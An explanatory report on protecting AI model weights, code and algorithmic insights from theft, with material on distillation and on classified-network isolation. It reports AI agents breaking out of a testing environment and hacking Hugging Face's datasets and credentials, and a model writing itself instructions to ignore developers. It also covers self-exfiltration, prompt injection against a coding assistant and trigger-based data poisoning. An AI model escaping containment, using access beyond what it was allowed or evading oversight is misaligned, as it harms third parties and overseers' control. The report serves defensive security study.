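# Securing AI research environments against theft and leakage, and how this differs from containing an AI

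## Theft from outside and escape from inside are two different problems

AI developers hold trained models, the code that produced them and knowledge of how to build better ones. Securing a research environment means keeping all of this from rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Containing an AI system instead means limiting how the system itself can affect anything outside the environment its operators have assigned to it. The two tasks are easy to confuse because developers use some of the same barriers for both, especially isolated networks.

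Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an AI company's network and copies the file that holds the company's best model. The company still has the file and its products run as before, so months may pass before anyone notices. The company has lost only secrecy, but that loss is serious because someone else can now run the model. US agencies have publicly described a different kind of copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three agencies warned that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This method, called distillation, copies a model's abilities without touching its file.

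Escape from inside has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). This was a containment failure for OpenAI, because its systems acted where they had no authority to act, and it didn't require anyone to steal anything from OpenAI. For the company they attacked, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the same event looked like theft, because the intruder compromised internal datasets and service credentials, as The Indian Express reported in *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*.

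Exfiltration means moving protected data out of the system that holds it, without permission, as the intelligence service does with a model in the invented case. Leakage is the loss of protected information without a deliberate theft, or through a disclosure by someone with access, as when a researcher says too much at a conference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats both as losses of confidentiality, the security engineer's word for secrecy. Containment means limiting what an AI system can itself do to anything outside its assigned environment.

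A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program or AI agent running inside it can reach. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software.) An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. The protected system can be large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for AI developers, describes an air-gapped network that may span several distant sites with encrypted links between them. An air gap does not replace a sandbox. An agent running without a sandbox on an air-gapped network cannot contact an outside server, but it may still be able to interfere with other machines on its own network.

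### What a developer has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it, including by removing its developer's safeguards. The weights fit into an architecture, which is the model's structure before training begins. The code includes the programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to users. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from.

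These things do not all need the same protection. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, covers only the weights, partly because they are easier to guard. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for one of them to memorise and take elsewhere.

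Algorithmic insights are harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and sort them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training itself, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer further training. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks. With these improvements, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

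A thief who takes weights can use one model immediately. Stealing an insight provides no working model, but it may let a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to act on it build several generations of better ones. Insights can also be tiny. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. US prosecutors have since charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Such a recorder can pick up methods and plans, but not a weight file.

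Whether the same is true of weights comes down to arithmetic, and it helps to fix one example model for all such calculations. Let it have one trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

The example model's size is a round number, but it is the right order of magnitude. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to grow. A page of plain text takes up roughly 2,000 bytes, so the example model is as large as a billion pages, while a valuable insight would often fit on one.

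### Why weights are an unusual kind of secret

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on by word of mouth, and because a transfer of that size is harder to hide. Size hinders a thief who has to send the weights over a slow or closely watched connection, but it does little against one who can copy them to a disk and walk out, since two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. A developer therefore benefits from size only if it controls both its connections and what people carry out of the building.

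Size also doesn't prevent harmful actions, because a command that deletes a database or exploits a flaw in someone's server may be only a few hundred bytes long. A connection slow enough to make stealing 1.6 × 10^13 bits impractical would still carry that command almost at once.

A company can encrypt its stored weights, so that a thief who copies the file without the key gets nothing usable. But running a model means multiplying its inputs by its weights, and the chips in use today do this arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. A company that sells access to its model around the clock therefore has decrypted copies in memory around the clock. Engineers can still limit where the decrypted weights exist. In the design of Thiergart and colleagues, the weights reach the accelerator (the specialised chip that does the arithmetic) in encrypted form. Only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts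 its data again before the host computer can read any of it. The design still requires tamper protection for the chip's cores and memory, where the weights remain unencrypted during computation.

Many people can use a model without being able to read its weights. RAND points out that most uses don't need flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can put them behind a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns answers but offers no way to copy the weights. Researchers who study or modify the weights themselves are the exception, and they are harder to accommodate.

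Finally, the owner of stolen weights cannot revoke them the way they could change a stolen password. Even if the owner trains a new model, the stolen copy still works. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. To profit from the weights, a thief needs little besides the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

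A small qualification applies to very large models. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that developers find it hard to monitor models that people run on their own machines, but that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown demands can work. A criminal who needs to rent hardware for the example model might therefore leave a trail, but a state with its own data centres would not need to rent any.

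### RAND's attackers and the levels matched to them

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money an attacker can put into one operation. It also defines a security level for each capacity. The names in the table are only examples of who might have each capacity, and the dollar figures are upper limits.

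| Attacker capacity | People and time | Budget | Other means | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | SL3: likely stops them |
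| OC4: standard operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

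From the lowest level to the highest, the attacker's budget grows a millionfold and the assurance of protection weakens from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed to". OC3 includes both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. A company at SL2 has therefore not prepared for a disloyal employee. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

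RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route of attack was for each class of attacker. Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, and RAND placed the defence against a route in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. The scores are for a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

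The levels are cumulative. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds narrow interfaces and an insider-threat programme, SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the output rate, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network unless they are being used to serve customers. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose everything.

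The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Their views on those upper levels ranged from the claim that the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top levels are best read as informed targets, because nobody has publicly shown that a given list of measures stops a billion-dollar intelligence operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, adds in his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against such an operation.

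RAND built the scale to measure protection against theft, and it has no category for an AI system that misbehaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no budget or staff of their own, and they started from inside a company's systems. The nearest match is the insider in OC3, and Thiergart and colleagues class a model that sabotages research or exfiltrates itself as a distinct form of insider threat. Self-exfiltration is both theft and escape, because the escaping model takes its weights with it. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against state attackers to cover much of the threat from such models, but their March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to it.

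## How weights, code and methods leave AI companies

Attackers can obtain an AI company's weights, code or methods by breaking into its network, bribing an engineer, carrying off a disk or querying the finished product. RAND's report on model weights lists 38 such attack vectors in nine categories. It includes a vector if the researchers found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. It also includes vectors without such evidence if most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely to work, or if several of those experts testified to cases that had never become public. Most of the listed vectors have therefore already worked, though mainly against banks, retailers, software companies and governments rather than AI developers.

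### Weights

Fifteen of the vectors, in four categories, are forms of ordinary computer intrusion. Attackers exploit flaws in a company's software to run their own commands on its machines. They steal or guess an employee's login, defeat the system that controls access, or get around it, for example through a badly configured server. None of this requires any knowledge of AI, and a minor weakness can be enough. The thieves who broke into the password manager LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Forgotten copies are a particular danger for weights, because training leaves behind checkpoints (saved states of a partly trained model) and researchers make temporary copies that nobody deletes.

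Another five vectors are specific to AI systems. Two of them, extraction and distillation, use the interface that a company offers its customers. The other three exploit the software and hardware that developers use to build and run models. RAND considers both less secure than what most software engineers are used to, partly because the field moves so fast. In January 2024, for instance, researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics processors that let a malicious program read another program's private memory on the same chip. Encrypting the stored file would not have protected a model's weights from this attack, because they are unencrypted in chip memory while the model runs.

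Three vectors pass through suppliers. Attackers reached the US retailer Target through a contractor that looked after its heating and air conditioning.

The remaining fifteen involve premises, people or signals. Seven rely on physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five are what intelligence services call human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion, or training an agent to become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. The last three cover wiretaps, networks with no internet connection, and the faint electrical, optical or acoustic signals that equipment gives off. Many experts think weights are too large to leak through such signals, but the key that decrypts them is small enough. A 256-bit key, a common length, is about 60 billion times smaller than the example model.

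Experts scored these routes against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even without reaching them. The scores therefore overstate how easily the same attack would work against a better-defended company and how often a whole operation would succeed.

Many routes are still cheap. For $400 a month, criminals can rent a phishing service that tricks people into giving up their login details and gets past common two-step login checks. That is well within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up the whole budget of an attacker in RAND's OC2 category, and the most expensive would exceed the budget of one in OC3.

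The experts judged eight vectors infeasible for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states at OC4 or OC5. RAND expects that only a few capable states could break the encryption underneath a login system, for example. States can also collect zero-days in bulk. Chinese law, for instance, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can break one layer after another. The price of a zero-day is also a poor guide to what a state can afford, because the state can use the same flaw in many operations once it has paid to find it.

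The experts largely agreed in their judgements about digital intrusion and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, recruitment and the capabilities of leading states, which matter most to a company preparing for SL4 or SL5. RAND suspects that its assessment understates the threat. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a list that relies on documented cases will tend to miss those attacks.

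RAND's count of leading models whose weights have leaked, "at least one" and "arguably two", rests on Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to outside researchers who applied for them, which made the weights' security depend on every recipient. Whoever posted the file probably never had to get past Meta's own defences.

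Mistakes can also expose large amounts of data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential material public, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token (a digital pass) covered more than its creator intended. That is 19 times the size of the example model. A weight file in the same storage would have had little protection from its size, because the system was built to deliver large files quickly and treated anyone with the token as a legitimate user.

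### Source code

A company's code is much smaller than its weights. A complete custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines, according to a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that extends RAND's method from weights to algorithmic insights. If a pipeline has 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, it takes up 2 million bytes, which is a millionth of the size of the example model and small enough to attach to an email. Engineers also keep code on the computers where they write it. A company can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but it would struggle to do the same with files that its staff edit all day.

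Thieves have repeatedly taken code and trade secrets from large technology companies. RAND cites Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, which stole source code from Microsoft in 2022 and obtained sensitive information at Nvidia and Samsung. The group's methods included targeted phishing and hijacking people's phone numbers. These methods worked against companies with large security budgets, though they are well short of what a state can do.

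AI coding assistants have added a new route. An assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may repeat a confidential method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. Outsiders can also exploit this access through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that an AI system will read and follow. In 2025 researchers described a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, that let an attacker use this technique to extract code and passwords from private repositories. Limiting an assistant to the access of the employee using it protects against theft and also helps contain the AI, because the assistant would be less useful to a thief and could do less damage if it misbehaved on its own.

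### Methods that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights are harder still to guard, because a company can only use them if its researchers know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They suggest judging each insight by its size, how many employees need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. How long it stays valuable also matters, since a rival may discover it independently within weeks.

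Defences suited to weights mostly assume that the secret is large and kept in one place. If a company slowed its outgoing connection until the example model took a year to send, a one-page description of a training method, a billionth of the size, would still get through in about 0.03 seconds. Keeping weights on servers prevents their theft from laptops, but no such rule can confine a training method, which researchers can remember and may discuss at conferences.

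The later report has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Setting the two lists side by side shows where the danger moves:

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
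| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

The four categories of ordinary intrusion shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while the categories covering people, surveillance and premises grow from 15 to 25. Part of this change comes from how finely each team divided the field, so the exact numbers mean little. The direction makes sense, though, because a microphone in a meeting room is very good for stealing a method that someone explains aloud but nearly useless for stealing a trillion weights.

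Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new and specific to insights. Three of these are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. Their examples of surveillance from inside come from espionage between governments. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952. An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room, which would be a corporate example of surveillance from inside.

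Two more of the new vectors concern what people know. Former employees take their knowledge with them and may not realise that some of it is confidential. Elicitation means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person reveals a secret without noticing. AI researchers are exposed to this because people in their profession value open discussion, and at a conference they can struggle to remember which details are already public. In the sixth new vector, which is more speculative, an attacker would tamper with a model's training data so that a later trigger made the model copy confidential material to a less protected place.

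The 20 experts who contributed to the study were most concerned about human intelligence. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These routes require little skill because they exploit the company's mistakes or weak procedures.

The US case against Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, shows how a single trusted employee can be enough to leak a company's technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment, without naming him, as an example of the danger from former employees. According to their summary, he uploaded proprietary technical information and then left to start his own technology company. Such an employee already has the access that an outside attacker would have to gain. Limits on outgoing data might catch a large upload, but they would not stop him from using what he remembered.

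A stolen method can stay useful for a long time. For example, someone who had learned how reinforcement learning from human feedback worked before its inventors published it could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading US ones on several tests using about a tenth of the computation, at least partly thanks to better algorithms. This shows the value of a good method, whether or not it was stolen. However, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

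### Five levels for protecting insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. A company first has to protect the underlying model at a suitable weight security level, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. It then adds measures to protect the insights. The two levels can differ, so a company that thinks attackers mainly want its weights might protect those at SL4 and its insights at ISL2.

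ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many companies already follow. At ISL2 a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it and has a fixed procedure for departing staff. ISL3 formalises this restricted sharing by dividing research into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. It also bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research and requires software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour.

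At ISL4, the company separates compartments with encryption, so that a spy who gets a job there can reach only one area of research. It shields rooms against radio signals and sound, restricts foreign travel and reviews what employees post on social media. It may also plant false information to find out who is leaking. At ISL5, employees cannot belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The company ends remote work on the protected insights and may provide living quarters on site.

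Unlike the barriers around weights, compartments are designed on the assumption that some people must know a secret, and are meant to prevent any one person from knowing all of them. This suits a military project with a settled design better than it suits AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise companies to organise work so that few people need access to several compartments, though this is hard to do in practice.

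The experts agreed on compartmentalization and on the danger from insiders, but split over physical protection. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought soundproof and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the study is more informative about how secrets leak than about how much secrecy a research team can tolerate.

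### What a public interface gives away

Companies reveal some information by selling their products. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons step by step before it answers, competitors know that the approach works. Outsiders can also extract part of a model through its interface without breaking in.

Extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. RAND reports that by 2024 researchers had done this for a small part of several OpenAI models, using the same access any paying customer has. They recovered the embedding matrix, a table of weights that a language model uses in its last step to turn a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because there are far more scores than internal numbers, the scores follow a fixed pattern, which researchers can work out from enough answers.

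This is a real loss of weights, but a small one. Suppose the example model knows 100,000 tokens and works with a list of 10,000 internal numbers at its last step. The table then has

100,000 × 10,000 = 10^9 weights

which is a thousandth of the model's 10^12. The rest lie behind many further layers of calculation, and answers reveal them far less directly. RAND's experts disagreed completely about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions running from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Nor is it clear how useful a fraction of the weights would be.

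Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. It does not recover the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and structure. Its developer still needs a pretrained model to start from and the computing power to continue training it. A thief who steals weights gets everything the original model could do, while distillation produces a partial copy that is best at the kinds of task for which the developer collected answers.

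RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors because it can produce a model that works like the original. Most barriers against theft don't prevent it. Even if a company keeps its weights in an isolated building with armed guards, others can still copy the model's abilities as long as customers anywhere can ask it questions.

### Hidden reasoning and the accusations of 2026

The most valuable material for distillation is a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. These steps include abandoned approaches and corrections, so a model trained on them can learn more than it would from the answer alone. Developers therefore hide them. But they need the reasoning again when a conversation continues. Instead of storing it, they encrypt it, send it to the customer's computer, and get it back with the next request.

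In July 2026 researchers found that they could read an advanced model's encrypted reasoning by giving it to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The company's own system decrypted the material for the weaker model, so the researchers didn't have to break the encryption. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, the researchers warned that the method could also expose customers' passwords. The companies closed the gap after the researchers alerted them.

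OpenAI's repair was incomplete. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint found another way to extract the same material in August. OpenAI's interface can compress a long conversation into an encrypted summary, a feature called compaction. Xint got GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning into such a summary and had two older models read it back. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, and Xint published its findings three days later. Xint did not train a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its findings do not show how much a competitor would gain from it.

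Compaction, the feature that let outsiders get information out, had already caused OpenAI a different problem. In September the company reported that an unreleased model had, in rare cases during training, written unauthorised instructions to itself in its own summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers.

OpenAI says that people associated with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, were at the core of a large-scale attempt to extract reasoning in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The company says more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, mostly in spikes on 24 and 25 July. It did not say how many requests succeeded, and it isn't sure that a single group was behind them all.

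Anthropic made similar accusations in September. It said that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, and had got Anthropic's model Claude to turn saved reasoning data back into readable text. It attributed seven distillation campaigns in all to laboratories based in China. It had also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation in June.

Limits on individual customers do not help much against these campaigns because each account sends few requests. OpenAI received about four per account, and Anthropic fewer than six per account per day, neither of which would look excessive for an ordinary customer. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on how many answers one set of login details can obtain, but a campaign can get round it by opening more accounts, so the developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together.

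A company can also make a model's hidden reasoning harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and attackers may find methods that it did not try. If the 0.2% rate applied to each of 16,000 requests, about 32 would succeed, compared with 8,640 at the older rate, and 32 pieces of reasoning would be of little use for training a model. But the new safeguards protect only the reasoning, so a distiller can still train on the answers shown to customers.

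### Is distillation stealing?

Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its model Kimi K3, and outside evidence has not settled the question. The researchers who first extracted the hidden reasoning also asked several open-weight models 90 questions and gave them the first few words of reasoning captured from closed models. Kimi K3 often continued in a strikingly similar way, while the reasoning of a DeepSeek model and a US model called Inkling did not resemble Claude's. The similarity is suspicious, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

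Distillation itself also has defenders. Developers have used it for years to make small, cheap models out of large ones, and OpenAI calls it a common technique. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", according to The Indian Express, and argued that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. On this view, a customer who learns from a product's answers takes only what the seller handed over. OpenAI's account of the July campaign partly supports this, since nobody broke its encryption or got into a database.

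OpenAI objects to distillation without permission mainly on safety grounds. A student model can acquire its teacher model's skill at finding flaws in software without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse to help with an attack. This argument applies whether or not distillation counts as theft, since the problem would remain even if the student's developer had paid for every answer. Its strength depends on how much dangerous ability the student gains that its developer could not have given it by other means. OpenAI has been studying how much more skill in cyberattacks a student gains when it is trained on the teacher's exact reasoning as well as the visible answers.

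Much of the dispute comes from using "stealing" for different acts. Training on answers a company sold is at most a breach of its terms of use, and "stealing" is a strong word for that. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities is fraud, however the answers are used. Extracting reasoning that a company encrypted comes closest to theft in the ordinary sense, because it takes a secret the company tried to keep.

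## How military and intelligence networks are isolated

At RAND's highest security level, model weights stay on a completely isolated network. Armed forces and intelligence services have run such networks for decades, and most of the methods an AI company could use come from them. Suppose an analyst at a US defence contractor writes a ten-page Top Secret report on a foreign submarine. Colleagues at another site need to read it, and a ship's captain who works on a less secret network needs one of its findings. Getting the information to these readers means passing most of the barriers that US agencies put around their secrets.

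The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of the damage that disclosure would do. Material that could expose intelligence sources or methods, such as the submarine report, gets extra protection as sensitive compartmented information. Staff may normally handle it only in a SCIF, a room or building built to US intelligence rules. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum restored the Committee on National Security Systems as the main authority on the security of classified computers. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, can also issue emergency orders that contractors must follow, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026).

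### A separate network for each level

An analyst has two computers, one on a Top Secret network and one on an ordinary network for email and the web. Each network has its own cables and servers, so an intruder who breaks into the analyst's email from the internet finds no connection to the Top Secret network. The US military calls its Secret network SIPRNet, and US agencies share Top Secret intelligence over a separate network called JWICS.

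Separating networks does little against an attack that starts inside one. If a supplier delivers a computer with malicious software already on it, that software can spread across the Top Secret network much as it would across any other. Attackers have also breached air-gapped networks through infected drives that someone carried over from another network.

Some classified networks are isolated from the internet at large but are not air-gapped. They connect to networks at other classification levels through devices that filter what passes, so their security depends partly on those filters.

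### Rules for reading and writing

Separate computers were expensive, so in the early 1970s US military researchers wanted one machine that could safely serve people with different clearances. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) presented a mathematical model of such a machine and defined a compromise as access to information by someone who lacks the clearance for it or has no need to know it.

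The model's two best-known rules apply to programs, which act at the level of the person using them. Write L for a level, with Secret as 1 and Top Secret as 2:

A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file).

A program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file).

With two levels there are four cases:

| Program's level | Secret file | Top Secret file |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Read and write | Write only |
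| Top Secret | Read only | Read and write |

The second rule guards against Trojan horses, programs with a hidden function that the user would not have chosen. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* gives the example of a word processor that secretly copies other people's private files into its programmer's directory. Suppose a colleague with only a Secret clearance wrote the word processor that the analyst uses. When the analyst opens the submarine report, the program runs at Top Secret and is allowed to read it. Under the reading rule alone, the program could then save a copy in the colleague's Secret folder, and the colleague could open that copy without breaking any rule. The writing rule blocks the copying, because a program running at Top Secret may not write to a Secret file.

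The 1973 report covered only the first rule. The second came later, during a period of modelling between 1972 and 1975 that *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (Bell, 2005) calls a "concentrated burst".

Taken literally, the writing rule would stop an analyst with a Top Secret clearance from ever writing a Secret memo. The model therefore gives each user a maximum level and a current one. The analyst can log in at Secret to write the memo, but can't open Top Secret reports during that session. The model can't stop the analyst from remembering part of a report and typing it into the memo. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, users must be trusted not to disclose secrets outside the computer. Some programs, such as those that release files at a lower level after a review, also need an exemption from the writing rule, and a flaw in one of them could undo the protection.

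Another weakness visible in the table is that the two rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. A Secret program can't read the submarine report but may write to it, so it could overwrite the report with nonsense.

Programs can also communicate without opening each other's files. A Top Secret program could fill and empty a shared disk in a pattern, and a Secret program could measure the free space and read the pattern as ones and zeros. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it for communication. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that these access rules do not cover such channels.

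The model's definition of security also has a gap. Slides from Portland State University (2008) explain the proof that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and every change leads to another secure state. But a system could relabel the submarine report as Secret and then give it to the colleague, and each state along the way would satisfy the rules. McLean (1987) pointed out that the model does not itself forbid such relabelling, and that a complete ban would be too restrictive. Offices need to declassify documents, so a person has to decide when a label may change.

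### The room around the computer

Most secure rooms look like ordinary offices, apart from their heavy doors, unusual locks and lack of personal electronics. The US private sector has more than ten thousand secure areas, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026).

US intelligence agencies build SCIFs under a directive called ICD 705. The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). They are meant to prevent people from overhearing or glimpsing secrets, signals from escaping, and break-ins from going unnoticed.

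The suggested standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, each about 16 millimetres thick, on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs. An intruder with a saw could get through it, so the room also depends on alarms and on guards who can respond within 15 minutes. Stronger walls are for rooms where staff leave secrets out of the safe when they go home and where no fence, guard force or controlled building provides outer security. For these walls, builders add plywood or a steel mesh fixed to the studs every 15 centimetres. A concrete vault has walls at least 20 centimetres thick.

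Spies can also hide a microphone in a room's wall during construction. The rules therefore give preference to US companies that employ US citizens, and suggest identity checks and random searches at the building site. In the foreign countries where the technical threat is greatest, observers watch workers without clearances from the start, and may begin during work on the public areas next door.

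Construction rules protect the submarine report from burglars, eavesdroppers in the corridor and dishonest builders, but not from an employee who is allowed in the room or from malicious software on the computer.

The rules are also changing. A January 2025 memorandum required all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that stricter shielding requirements would mean completely rebuilding many, possibly most, existing SCIFs. In May 2026 the government stopped requiring organisations to submit upgrade plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. Version 1.5.1 of the rules still applies, and a revision is coming. Cushman & Wakefield, a property company with an interest in such projects, advises contractors not to wait, because a new SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or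 longer to plan, build and accredit.

### Signals that leave the room

The changing currents in a computer and its cables give off faint radio waves. With the right equipment, someone outside the building may be able to pick them up and work out some of what the computer is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these unintended signals and the defences against them. The name is not an acronym (Strategic Solutions Unlimited, *Understanding what is TEMPEST in SCIF construction and TEMPEST mitigations*).

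One defence is to line the room with a continuous metal shell, which reflects and absorbs radio waves so that very little gets through. Doors, air ducts, pipes and power cables interrupt the shell, and builders have to treat each separately. Distance also weakens the signal. In open space, its power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver ten times further away gets a hundredth of the power. Under the 2020 specifications, a TEMPEST specialist can require shielding for a SCIF that processes information electronically if the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area its security staff can inspect, so a site with a lot of land around it may not need shielding.

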